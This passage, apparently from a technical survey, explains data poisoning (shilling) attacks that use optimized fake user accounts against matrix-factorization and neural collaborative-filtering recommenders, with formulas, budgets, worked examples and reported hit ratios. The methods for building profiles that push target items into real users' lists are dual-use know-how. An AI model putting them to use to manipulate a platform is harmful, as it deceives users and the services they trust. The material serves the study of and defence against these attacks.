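# Poisoning matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering with optimized fake users

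## Recommenders that learn latent factors, and how fake users reach them

A recommender system picks a short list of items that a person will probably like from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops, film and music services and news sites all use them. Many rely on collaborative filtering, which learns only from users' past behavior and needs no description of the items. Anyone who can register accounts can therefore change what other people see by supplying the right fake data. Researchers call this data poisoning or, in older papers, shilling.

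The attacks covered here compute the fake accounts' ratings by optimization, using a model of how the recommender learns. They target two families of recommenders. Matrix factorization (MF) describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists. Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) passes similar lists through a neural network.

### The user-item matrix

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with one row per user and one column per item. With explicit feedback, each filled cell holds a rating the user gave, say from 1 to 5 stars. Most cells are empty, and the recommender's job is to predict them. MovieLens-100K, a film dataset common in this literature, has 100,000 ratings from 943 users on 1,682 films, which fill about 6 percent of the table. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses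 Yelp data with 504,713 ratings from 11,534 users on 25,229 items, which fill less than 0.2 percent.

Many services have few ratings and rely on implicit feedback, such as purchases, clicks and viewing records, which doesn't record dislikes. Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television shows, and in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* they point out that someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may not know it exists. A viewing record doesn't prove that someone liked the show either, since the viewer may have been asleep.

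### Latent factors and two training losses

An MF model gives each user $u$ a vector of latent factors $x_u$ and each item $i$ a vector of latent factors $y_i$ of the same length, and predicts the user's rating of the item as the inner product $\hat r_{ui} = x_u^\top y_i$. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reports that these vectors usually have 20 to 100 factors, and illustrates the idea with two. One axis of its map runs from serious to escapist films, and the other from films aimed at women to films aimed at men. A fictional user, Gus, is in the same corner as *Dumb and Dumber* and opposite *The Color Purple*, so the model predicts that he will love the first and hate the second. A real system learns the axes from the ratings, without labels, and some of them have no meaning that a person can recognize.

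For explicit ratings, training looks for the vectors that best reproduce the known cells. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of user-item pairs with a rating $r_{ui}$, the loss is

$$\min_{X,Y} \sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}} \left(r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\right).$$

The first term is the squared error on observed ratings, which excludes empty cells. The second term keeps the vectors small so that the model does not just memorize its data. The operator sets this term's strength, $\lambda$. Practical systems often add baseline terms to account for harsh users and well-liked items, but Fang and colleagues attack the plain version above.

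Clicks need a different loss. A model fitted only to observed clicks would see nothing but ones, and could do well by predicting a one everywhere. Weighted regularized matrix factorization (WRMF), the model that Hu and colleagues introduced, therefore fits every cell of the table:

$$\min_{X,Y} \sum_{u}\sum_{i} w_{ui}\left(p_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\right).$$

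Here $p_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ has interacted with item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_{ui}$ is the confidence placed in that entry. Hu and colleagues set $w_{ui} = 1 + 40\,r_{ui}$, where $r_{ui}$ is the number of times the viewer watched the show in full, so one complete viewing has a weight of 41 and an empty cell has a weight of 1. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) gives an example with a much smaller gap, using weights of 2 and 1. In both cases, an obscure item starts with thousands of low-weight zeros, which an attacker must outweigh to promote it.

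Both losses are awkward to minimize over all the vectors at once. But an ordinary least-squares formula gives the best user vectors when the item vectors are fixed, and vice versa. Alternating least squares switches between these two steps until the vectors settle, which typically took ten rounds for Hu and colleagues.

### A small prediction, before and after fake users

Take a user, Ana, with factors (2, 1), and four films that she has not rated.

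| Film | Item factors | Ana's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2.0, 0.5) | 2 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| B | (1.5, 1.0) | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 4.0 |
| C | (0.5, 2.5) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 3.5 |
| T | (1.0, 0.5) | 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 |

The recommender sorts the unrated films by score and shows the first K. With K = 2, Ana sees A and B.

Now suppose that T is the target item, the one an attacker wants to promote, and that it has a single rating so far: 3 stars, from a real user whose factors are also (2, 1). With the user vectors fixed and $\lambda = 1$, the least-squares formula for the film's vector is

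$$y_T = \left(\lambda I + \sum_{u} x_u x_u^\top\right)^{-1} \sum_{u} r_{uT}\, x_u,$$

where the sums run over everyone who rated T. This gives the (1.0, 0.5) in the table. Add two fake users who also have factors (2, 1) and who each give T 5 stars, and the same formula gives roughly (1.63, 0.81). Ana's predicted rating for T rises to 4.06, just above film B, and her list becomes A and T, though she has done nothing. (In a full retraining all the other vectors would shift as well. The example holds them still.)

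The attacker cannot assign the factors (2, 1) to a fake user directly, because the recommender computes that vector from the account's own ratings. An account that rates only T gets a vector pointing in the direction T already points, so it cannot turn T towards anyone new. To do that, the account must also rate other items, called filler items. The attack has less effect when the target already has many real ratings. If twenty real users like the first one had given T 3 stars, the same two fake accounts would have raised Ana's predicted rating only from 2.97 to 3.15.

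### The attacker's budget and goals

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) set out the threat model that most later work follows. The attacker adds a limited number of accounts, each account rates a limited number of items, and every rating stays within the permitted range. The recommender then trains on the real and fake ratings together. The attacker does not break into anyone's account or change the recommender's code.

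Two numbers describe the budget. *Attack size* is the number of fake users as a percentage of the number of real users. The *filler budget* is the maximum number of items each fake user may rate besides the target. Fang and colleagues use an attack size of 3 percent and 20 filler items as their defaults. On their Yelp data, that means about 346 accounts and 7,300 ratings, or 1.4 percent of the existing ratings. Some older papers calculate attack size as a percentage of all profiles in the system instead of real users, which makes little difference at these sizes. The cap on filler items helps conceal the fake users, since real users mostly rate few items and an account with thousands of ratings stands out.

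The usual measure of success is the *hit ratio*, HR@K, the share of real users whose top K recommendations include the target item:

$$\mathrm{HR@}K(t) = \frac{\text{number of real users with } t \text{ in their top } K}{\text{number of real users}}.$$

When the attacker has several targets, a user counts as a hit if at least one target appears in their list. The hit ratio can stay the same even when predicted ratings change a lot. For example, with one fake account instead of two, Ana's predicted rating for T would rise by more than a star, to 3.64, but her list of two would not change. Every list has exactly K places, so the hit ratios of all items add up to K, as long as no user runs out of unrated items. The average film in a catalogue of 1,682 therefore has an HR@10 of about 0.6 percent.

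Attackers have three possible goals. *Promotion*, or a push attack, puts the target item into more recommendation lists. *Demotion*, or a nuke attack, removes it from them. *General degradation* makes all recommendations worse so that people stop trusting the service; Li and colleagues call this an availability attack. Most of the optimized attacks aim at promotion. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, justify that choice by noting that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others over it.

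### Who would do this, and with what data

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attribute promotion and demotion mainly to individual sellers and degradation to competing platforms. Sellers have a financial motive, as Tang and colleagues cite a report that one extra star on a product raises its seller's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Dishonest promotion also has precedents outside recommenders. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, recall that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to advertising films with quotes from critics who did not exist. But they found no evidence of shilling in MovieLens, the film recommender that their research group runs, when they looked for it because a user was sure that it was helping new releases.

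An attacker needs data on real users to optimize fake ones, and many sites publish it. Huang and colleagues note that anyone can write a crawler to collect users' ratings from Amazon or Yelp. Tang and colleagues add follower lists on Twitter and upvotes on Quora. The assumption that attackers can get the data looks safer for ratings and reviews than for the viewing histories and click logs that WRMF was built for, which services have less reason to publish.

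### Attacks made by hand

The first attacks on recommenders needed very little data. Lam and Riedl tested two kinds of fake user. Their RandomBot gives the target films the highest rating and draws its rating for every other film from a normal distribution with the dataset's overall mean (3.6 stars) and standard deviation (1.1). The AverageBot does the same but centres each draw on that film's own average, so it needs to know the average rating of every film. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues note in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that recommenders often display these averages. Researchers now call the two methods the *random attack* and the *average attack*.

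They suit an older type of recommender, the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts Ana's rating from the ratings of users who resemble her. A fake user whose ratings are a little like everyone's can become a neighbour of every user. On a MovieLens dataset with 7,463 users, Lam and Riedl found that 100 AverageBots, an attack size of 1.3 percent, raised predictions for 22 target films by 1.3 stars on average. The average number of target films in a user's top 40 list rose from 0.57 to more than eleven. The same number of RandomBots moved predictions by 0.83 stars. Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the lists. The effect also depended heavily on the algorithm, as predictions from a recommender that compared items instead of users shifted by less than half a star under AverageBots and by less than a tenth of a star under RandomBots.

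The *bandwagon attack* does not require knowing the items' average ratings. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, describe a fake user who gives the highest rating to the target and a few best-sellers, then rates other items at random. Because so many people have rated the best-sellers, the fake user shares rated items with many real users, and an outsider can identify the best-sellers without any access to the site. In their tests, the attack worked about as well as the average attack.

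Lam and Riedl's bots rated all 3,404 films in the system, and the two concede that an operator could spot them from that alone. Later papers keep these attacks as baselines but give them the same filler budget as the other attacks. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the random attack picks 30 filler items at random, while the bandwagon attack takes a tenth of its fillers from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and the rest from what remains. With this budget, the attacks have a modest effect on a neural recommender. On MovieLens-100K, with an attack size of 5 percent, HR@10 for randomly chosen targets rose from 0.25 percent to 0.78 percent under the random attack and 0.81 percent under the bandwagon attack, or from about two of the 943 real users to seven or eight. On a sparser set of music data from Last.fm, the random attack reached 2.2 percent and the bandwagon attack only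 1.8, so popular fillers did not help there. These figures are weak evidence of whether recommenders have become harder to fool since 2004, because the algorithm, the measure and the number of ratings per account all changed.

Li and colleagues warn that an operator who tests a system only against such recipes can badly underestimate a capable attacker, because the recipes are not tailored to how the particular recommender learns. Tang and colleagues add that fake users made this way resemble one another, sometimes closely enough for standard detectors to pick them out as a cluster. They also note that a recipe written for one goal is hard to reuse for another.

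## What the attacker optimizes

Unlike the handmade attacks, an optimized attack searches for the ratings that get the best response from the recommender. Since the response depends on training, the search has two levels. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the fake ratings. At the inner level, a recommender trains on the real and fake ratings together. Write $R$ for the real ratings, $\tilde R$ for the fake ones, $\theta$ for everything the recommender learns (in MF, all the latent factors) and $\hat R_{\theta}$ for its predictions for real users. The attacker's problem is then

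$$\min_{\tilde R}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(\hat R_{\theta^*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big(R, \tilde R;\, \theta\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's ordinary training loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the attack goes well. Any change to $\tilde R$ changes $\theta^*$, so evaluating each candidate set of fake users exactly requires retraining a model. Attackers cannot retrain the real recommender at will, so they usually train their own model, called a surrogate model.

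Li and colleagues used this two-level structure in 2016, defining the best attack as the one that maximizes a utility of the retrained model. Tang and colleagues wrote out the two levels in 2020 and remarked that earlier papers had not discussed the problem in that form. This formulation is still the usual starting point. For instance, *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) uses it to attack recommenders built on graphs of users and items.

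### The constraints, and why nobody solves the problem exactly

With $\mathcal{U}$ for the real users and $\mathcal{V}$ for the fake ones, the budget is

$$|\mathcal{V}| \le \delta\,|\mathcal{U}|, \qquad \|\tilde r_v\|_0 \le n+1, \qquad \tilde r_{vi} \in \{0, 1, \dots, r_{\max}\}.$$

The share $\delta$ is the attack size. Accounts take effort to create and fill, and Mobasher and colleagues point out that a site can limit how fast a profile grows, which favors few accounts with short profiles. The constraint on $\|\tilde r_v\|_0$, the number of nonzero entries in fake user $v$'s profile, limits each account to $n$ filler items plus the target. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, set the cap to the average number of items per real user, 38 on their MovieLens data. The allowed values are those the site's rating form accepts, with 0 for an unrated item, or just 0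 and 1 for clicks. Li and colleagues instead let ratings take any value in a symmetric range, and shift the MovieLens scale to run from −2 to 2.

The hit ratio is the obvious objective, and both Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues start with it. Maximizing it is a non-convex integer program, with integers because ratings are whole numbers of stars. In a convex problem, the point halfway between any two permitted solutions is also permitted and scores no worse than their average. The cap on items rules this out. Under a cap of twenty, for example, the midpoint between two profiles that rate entirely different sets of twenty films is a profile that rates forty. Training is also non-convex, because an MF model multiplies two sets of unknowns. And since the hit ratio changes only when the target enters or leaves a user's list, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction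 for improvement.

Fang and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard in general, and trying every possible attack is infeasible. In the check-in data that Tang and colleagues use, 131 fake users and about 14,000 venues give the attacker about 1.8 million yes-or-no choices, or roughly $2^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible attacks. Limiting how many items each fake user can click still leaves too many to try. For 60 fake users with 38 clicks each over 3,232 films, Xie and colleagues give an upper bound of about $10^{8000}$ combinations, each of which would need its own training run.

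*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) defines its goal in terms of the top-K lists and a measure of how unusual the fake profiles look. It adjusts its fake users over several rounds, using the lists that those accounts receive. Most attacks instead replace the hit ratio with a smooth objective and follow its gradient, which they compute by differentiating through the surrogate's training. The choice of objective matters because the attack optimizes that objective rather than the hit ratio itself.

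### Objectives made of predicted ratings

Li and colleagues define three utilities for the attacker to maximize. For an *availability attack*, the utility is the total change in predictions:

$$U^{\text{av}} = \sum_{(u,i)\notin\mathcal{E}} \left(\hat r_{ui} - \bar r_{ui}\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of rated cells and $\bar r_{ui}$ is the prediction of a recommender trained without fake users. This measures distance from the clean model's predictions, not from what people really think of the items. Their reported error uses the same yardstick, so it cannot reveal how much worse the recommendations became for users.

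For an *integrity attack*, their term for promotion or demotion, the utility is a weighted sum of predicted ratings over all real users and a chosen set of items $J_0$:

$$U^{\text{in}} = \sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \sum_{j\in J_0} w_j\, \hat r_{uj}.$$

A positive weight $w_j$ promotes item $j$ and a negative one demotes it. In the experiments, $J_0$ contains one film, which has a weight of 2 and an average predicted rating of around 0.8 on the −2 to 2 scale.

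The *hybrid* utility is $\mu_1 U^{\text{av}} + \mu_2 U^{\text{in}}$. With $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = -1$, the attacker both damages the system and demotes one film, though the damage is slightly less than under the pure availability goal. With $\mu_1 = -1$ and $\mu_2 = 1$, the attacker promotes the film while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

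The light-trace setting also penalizes changes to the target's own predicted ratings, because the sum in $U^{\text{av}}$ covers every unrated cell. If the attack raises the target's predicted rating by $d$ for a user who has not rated it, then with a weight of 2 that user adds $2d - d^2$ to the utility, which is largest at $d = 1$. So even an attack that changed no other predictions would do best by raising the target one point for each such user, whether or not that is enough to put it on anyone's list. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found the hybrid goal less well motivated than the pure ones. The reviewer also noted that, for the availability goal, optimized fake users did little better than random ones until they made up 10 or even 15 percent of profiles.

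### Three users and two fake profiles

The integrity utility is an imperfect stand-in for promotion because an item's average prediction can rise while its recommendations fall. Take the films A, B, C and T from the earlier example, where Ana's factors are (2, 1), and add two more users, Ben with factors (0.8, 1.6) and Cara with factors (0.5, 1.5). Each user sees a list of two films, and B is second on all three lists, so T enters a user's list if its score is higher than B's.

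The attacker can afford two fake users, who both give T 5 stars, and is choosing between two sets of filler ratings. Profile P would give each fake user the factors (1.6, 0.7). Profile Q would give them (2, 2). The least-squares formula, with the same single real rating for T as before, moves T's factors from (1.0, 0.5) to about (1.90, 0.65) under profile P and to (1.0, 1.3) under profile Q. Holding everything else still gives these predictions:

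| User | Score of film B | T before the attack | T under profile P | T under profile Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.00 | 2.50 | **4.45** | 3.30 |
| Ben | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.56 | **2.88** |
| Cara | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.93 | **2.45** |
| Average | | 1.78 | 2.98 | 2.88 |
| Lists that include T | | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Profile P gives T a higher average predicted score than profile Q does, but puts it on fewer recommendation lists. P lifts T well above film B for Ana, which raises the average enough to make up for narrowly missing Ben's and Cara's lists. Q leaves T far short of Ana's list but just gets it onto the other two. An attacker who maximizes the integrity utility would therefore pick P and reach one person instead of two. Mobasher and colleagues had warned in 2005 that a strong shift in predictions does not guarantee a recommendation, so they also measured hit ratio.

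### Objectives made of rankings

Later attacks compare the target's score with the scores of the items it has to displace. Fang and colleagues take each item $i$ on user $u$'s list $\Gamma_u$ and apply a sigmoid to the gap between its score and the target's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = \sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} g\left(\hat r_{ui} - \hat r_{ut}\right), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}.$$

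The value of $g$ is close to 1 when the listed item is well ahead of the target and close to 0 when the target is well ahead. The width $b$ sets how sharply $g$ switches between the two. At the paper's setting of 0.01, $g$ is nearly a step, so the loss roughly counts the listed items that still outrank the target. Once the target is well ahead of an item, raising its score further barely lowers the loss. The gradient is also small for a user when the target is far behind, since $g$ is already within 0.0001 of its limit at a gap of a tenth of a star. The loss keeps falling as the target climbs from the bottom of a list to the top, although the hit ratio does not change.

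Huang and colleagues, whose target is a neural recommender with scores between 0 and 1, compare the target only with the weakest item on the list $L_u$:

$$\ell_u = \max\left\{\min_{i\in L_u} \log \hat r_{ui} - \log \hat r_{ut},\; -\kappa\right\}.$$

The full loss sums this term over the users who have not yet rated the target. With $\kappa = 0$, a user contributes nothing once the target is on their list, so the optimization focuses on users whose lists don't yet include it. A positive $\kappa$ keeps the loss falling until the target's score is $e^{\kappa}$ times that of the lowest-scoring item on the list. This margin helps keep the target on the list if the real recommender's scores differ slightly from those of the attacker's copy. The logarithm makes the loss depend on score ratios instead of differences, which stops users with high predicted scores from dominating the sum.

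Tang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss familiar from classification. It treats each user's scores as if they were the outputs of a classifier and the target $t$ as the right answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = -\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \log \frac{\exp(\hat r_{ut})}{\sum_{i} \exp(\hat r_{ui})}.$$

The denominator includes every item in the catalogue, so raising all scores by the same amount doesn't change the objective. For several targets, Xie and colleagues sum one such term per target. This is stricter than the hit ratio, which requires only one of the targets to appear on a list.

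These formulas give different results for the two fake profiles. Here, the sigmoid and the hinge use each user's list from before the attack, with $b = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0$.

| Objective | Profile P | Profile Q | Preferred profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed ratings (Li and colleagues), higher is better | 8.94 | 8.63 | P |
| Sigmoid of gaps (Fang and colleagues), lower is better | 4.99 | 4.00 | Q |
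| Log-score hinge (Huang and colleagues), lower is better | 0.24 | 0.19 | Q |
| Softmax cross-entropy (Tang and colleagues), lower is better | 5.78 | 5.93 | P |
| Lists that include T | 1 | 2 | Q |

The softmax selects the wrong profile here, and in practice it may behave more like a sum of ratings than its formula suggests. Its derivative with respect to a user's score for the target is $-(1 - p_{ut})$, where $p_{ut}$ is the target's share of the softmax. WRMF fits its scores to zeros and ones. If they stay in that range, the target's share among 14,000 venues cannot exceed about 0.02 percent. The derivative is then almost exactly −1 for every user, whether the target is already on the list, one place below it, or far below it. This gives the gradient of the integrity utility plus a small downward push on every other item. An attacker could sharpen the loss by scaling up the scores before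 applying the softmax.

Fang and colleagues compared their attack, which uses a sigmoid loss over all real users, with the two attacks from Li and colleagues. On Yelp, with an attack size of 0.5 percent, it reached an HR@10 of 23 percent, while the older attacks reached 16 and 18 percent. At an attack size of 5 percent, it reached 68 percent, and both older attacks reached 64 percent. Fang and colleagues attribute the advantage to targeting the recommendation lists, which fits the three-user example. But the attacks also differ in how they choose filler items and ratings, so the change of objective cannot explain the whole advantage.

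Newer objectives have not moved the numbers much when attacker and victim use the same kind of model. Xie and colleagues compared several on MovieLens-1M, with WRMF in both roles, five targets and an attack size of 1 percent. One, named DADA, gives more weight to users who are easy to sway while spreading its effort over diverse groups. Another, DDSP, promotes items that users already like along with the targets. With no attack, 6.1 percent of real users had a target in their top 20. The softmax attack from Tang and colleagues raised that to 7.4 percent, DADA to 7.6 and DDSP to 7.7, and the reported variation of 0.4 points for each covers the differences between them. (Xie and colleagues' own addition is to minimize the attack loss for the worst model in a small neighborhood of the surrogate, in case the surrogate is wrong.)

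Some attacks still use summed scores. To target one group of users, such as women, while leaving everyone else alone, Xie and colleagues maximize the target item's average predicted score inside the group minus its average outside the group. The second average includes only users who do not already have the target on their list. This objective has the weakness seen with profile P, because one large gain inside the group can outweigh several near misses.

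### From whole stars to gradients, and back

Even with a smooth objective, the problem remains discrete because ratings are integers and the cap on items counts nonzero entries. Attackers relax both constraints, optimize, and then convert the result into profiles that the site would accept. Each step can lose some of the gain from optimization.

Fang and colleagues relax the attacker's problem by letting a fake user's rating of each item be any number $w_{vi}$ between 0 and $r_{\max}$. The relaxed training loss includes the fake user's value for every item in the catalogue, so a zero acts as a rating of zero stars and affects that item's factors, whereas in the original problem a zero is an empty cell that training ignores. On Yelp, the attacker therefore optimizes a fake user who has rated all 25,229 businesses, then injects one who has rated 21.

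To keep most of those values small, they add the penalty $\eta\|w_v\|_1$, which is $\eta$ times the sum of the ratings, and afterwards keep the $n$ items with the largest values. The budget limits the number of items, but the penalty grows with the total number of stars, so five one-star ratings add as much to it as one five-star rating. This procedure also keeps an item only if the optimization gives it a high rating, so it would drop a filler item whose best use was a low rating that pushed its factors away from the target's. Li and colleagues' disguised variant avoids this by keeping the $B$ items with the largest absolute values on a scale centered at zero, so strong dislikes can also be kept.

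Huang and colleagues minimize $\|y_v\|_2^2 + \eta\sum_u \ell_u$ for a fake profile $y_v$. They choose the squared $\ell_2$ norm over the $\ell_1$ penalty because $\ell_1$ produces sparse profiles, and they want filler items to vary across accounts. The $\ell_2$ penalty shrinks large ratings most and rarely sets any to exactly zero, so it does little to enforce the cap. The final selection of the top $n$ items enforces it instead.

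Both attacks then discard the optimized ratings and keep only the list of filler items. The target item gets the maximum rating, and each filler item gets a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to real ratings, to make the account look ordinary. Any gain that depended on a filler's exact rating is lost.

Li and colleagues' basic attack instead picks $B$ random items for each fake user and optimizes only their ratings, clipping any value that leaves the permitted range. This makes the constraints easy to satisfy, but the attack can never discover that different filler items would have worked better. Another NIPS reviewer suspected that this "may severely harm the effectiveness", but acknowledged that the experiments showed no sign of it. Fang and colleagues' comparison partly supports those experiments. On Yelp, the basic attack trailed the disguised variant, which does choose its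 items, by about one percentage point at an attack size of 0.5 percent and matched it at 5 percent.

For click data, the optimized fractions have to be converted to 0 or 1. Tang and colleagues set every entry of at least $\rho$ to 1 and the rest to 0, with $\rho = 0.2$ because it worked best in their search. Since their algorithm does this after every update, an entry at 0 becomes a click if one update raises it by at least 0.2, but a click disappears only if one update lowers it by more than 0.8. Smaller changes are discarded before the next update. The threshold also doesn't limit the number of clicks per account. Xie and colleagues instead keep each fake user's $N$ highest-scoring items, which meets the cap exactly but forces each account to use all $N$ clicks, even if some are useless.

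Fang and colleagues simplify further by building fake users one at a time, each optimized against a system that already contains the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues do the same, with the option of adding several at once to save time. Each new fake user can compensate for the shortcomings of earlier ones, but the method never revises those earlier users, so it can miss a way of dividing the work among them that is effective only when all of them are present.

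The problem remains non-convex under all of these relaxations because it still includes the recommender's training. The search can settle on a mediocre set of fake users, and which set it finds depends on where it starts. Using a neural surrogate on synthetic data, Tang and colleagues found that following the exact gradient did not produce the strongest attack. They suspect that the errors in an approximate gradient, which takes less computation, helped the search escape poor solutions.

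## Projected gradient ascent against matrix factorization

To follow the gradient of an attack objective, the attacker must know how each fake rating changes the trained model. Li and colleagues derived this for MF in 2016 in a method called projected gradient ascent (PGA). They assume the attacker has the full table of real ratings and knows the training algorithm and its settings. They defend these strong assumptions by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume an adversary knows how their system works, and by noting that an insider could leak the details.

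### The attack loop

The attacker starts by giving each fake user $B$ films, picked uniformly at random, and a random rating for each. Then the loop begins:

1. Train the MF model on the real and fake ratings together.
2. Compute how much the attacker's utility would change if each fake rating rose slightly.
3. Move every fake rating a small step in the direction that raises the utility.
4. Clip any rating that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit.
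5. Return to step 1, and stop when the ratings settle.

The clipping is the "projection" in the method's name. The lists of films never change.

Each round includes a complete training run, and one NIPS reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper doubted that the gain justified the computation and sophistication. Another pointed out that the paper has no convergence analysis, so the loop is not guaranteed to stop or to produce a good attack if it does.

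### The gradient from the optimality conditions

Step 2 uses the chain rule. The utility depends on the predicted ratings, the predictions depend on the latent factors, and the factors depend on the fake ratings. The first two dependencies are easy to differentiate, but the third is hard because the fake ratings affect the factors through training.

Li and colleagues get around this with a fact about finished training: at a minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to every factor vector is zero. Write $z_v$ for the factors of fake user $v$ and $\tilde r_{vi}$ for that user's rating of item $i$. For the item's factors $y_i$, the condition is

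$$\lambda y_i = \sum_{u}\left(r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)x_u + \sum_{v}\left(\tilde r_{vi} - z_v^\top y_i\right)z_v,$$

where the first sum runs over the real users who rated the item and the second over the fake ones. (The penalty in Li and colleagues' loss is $2\lambda$, which should put $2\lambda$ on the left. They print $\lambda$, a slip that only changes the scale of the setting.) Moving every term with $y_i$ to the left gives

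$$A_i\, y_i = \sum_{u} r_{ui}\,x_u + \sum_{v}\tilde r_{vi}\,z_v, \qquad A_i = \lambda I + \sum_{u} x_u x_u^\top + \sum_{v} z_v z_v^\top.$$

This is the least-squares formula from the example of Ana and film T. Now raise one fake rating $\tilde r_{vi}$ slightly and keep all the user vectors where they are. The matrix $A_i$ stays the same, and the right-hand side grows in the direction $z_v$. Therefore

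$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \tilde r_{vi}} = A_i^{-1} z_v, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat r_{ui}}{\partial \tilde r_{vi}} = x_u^\top A_i^{-1} z_v.$$

The second expression is how much real user $u$'s predicted rating of the item rises for each point added to the fake user's rating. It resembles an inner product between the two users' factors, so a fake user has the most influence on real users with similar factors. The inverse matrix shrinks that influence in directions where the item already has many raters.

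Li and colleagues' paper has $u_i$, their symbol for a real user's factors, where it should have $z_v$, the fake user's factors. The version in the conference proceedings has the same symbol. It must be a misprint, because the real user who shares a row number with the fake one is unrelated to the fake rating. Their appendix on a second type of recommender has the fake user's factors in the corresponding place, as does the derivation Fang and colleagues published in 2020.

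The formula is also approximate because Li and colleagues set the derivative of every real user's factors to zero, reasoning that the fake ratings do not alter the real ones. But the attack changes item factors, and a real user's factors depend on those of the items that user has rated, so full retraining would change the real users' factors too. Tang and colleagues later criticized the gradients in this and other early attacks as inexact.

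### Why rarely rated items are easier to move

With a single latent factor, the matrix $A_i$ becomes an ordinary number. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that three real users with factors 1, 1 and 2 have rated an item. A fake user with factor 2 rates it as well. Then

$$A_i = 1 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2) + 2^2 = 11,$$

and one extra point of fake rating moves the item's factor by $2/11$, or about 0.18. A real user with factor 1.5 sees the predicted rating rise by 0.27.

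If the item has sixty raters of the same kind, twenty times as many, the real users contribute 120 instead of 6 and $A_i$ is 125. The same extra point then moves the factor by $2/125$, or 0.016, and the predicted rating rises by only 0.024. The influence falls elevenfold instead of twentyfold because $\lambda$ and the fake user account for 5 of the original 11.

The fake rating enters the least-squares fit as one more data point, and each real rating limits how far it can move the item's factor. An item with few ratings is therefore easy to move, while a handful of fake accounts barely affects a best-seller. Each added fake user also reduces the effect of the others. If ten fake users with factor 2 all rated the first item, raising each of their ratings by one point would move its factor by $20/47$, or 0.43, which is far less than ten times 0.18.

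### What the gradient leaves out

For a pure promotion attack on one film, the printed formulas give every filler rating a gradient of exactly zero, so the fillers keep their random starting values. This happens because a real user's predicted rating of the target is $x_u^\top y_t$, the approximation keeps $x_u$ constant, and the only fake ratings that affect $y_t$ are those of the target itself. The updates therefore change only the fake ratings of the target, pushing them towards a limit of the permitted range.

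That limit is usually the maximum, but it is the minimum for a fake user whose tastes are opposite to those of most real users. With a factor of −2 instead of 2 in the example above, the derivative is $-2/11$, so lowering the fake rating raises the item's factor. If someone who dislikes what everyone else likes also dislikes the film, the model predicts higher ratings for it from everyone else.

Followed literally, PGA thus produces accounts that mostly give the target the top rating and rate other films at random, which is close to Lam and Riedl's RandomBot. Yet filler ratings do matter, as with profiles P and Q in the earlier example. A filler rating changes the fake user's factors, which in turn change how the fake user's rating moves the target. Li and colleagues do derive the first of these effects,

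$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \tilde r_{vi}} = \left(\lambda I + \sum_{j} y_j y_j^\top\right)^{-1} y_i,$$

with the sum over the items that the fake user rated. But it drops out of their gradient, since the utility counts only the predictions for real users, and the printed derivative of the item's factors treats $z_v$ as a constant. They don't mention combining the two.

The gap occurs only in pure promotion and demotion. When the attacker wants to disturb all predictions, or to promote a film while changing other predictions little, the utility depends on every film's factors, so each filler rating has its own gradient.

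The random draw of films also does not guarantee that fake users will rate the target film. In one test, Li and colleagues let each fake user rate 25 films out of 27,000, so only about one in a thousand would rate the target by chance. An attacker who wants to promote a film has to add it to the fake users' ratings explicitly, as Fang and colleagues do in their version of PGA.

### The nuclear-norm version

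An ordinary MF model has a fixed number of latent factors. Li and colleagues also attack a recommender that settles this number during training. It fits a complete table of predictions $M$ by solving

$$\min_{M} \sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}} \left(r_{ui} - M_{ui}\right)^2 + 2\lambda \|M\|_*.$$

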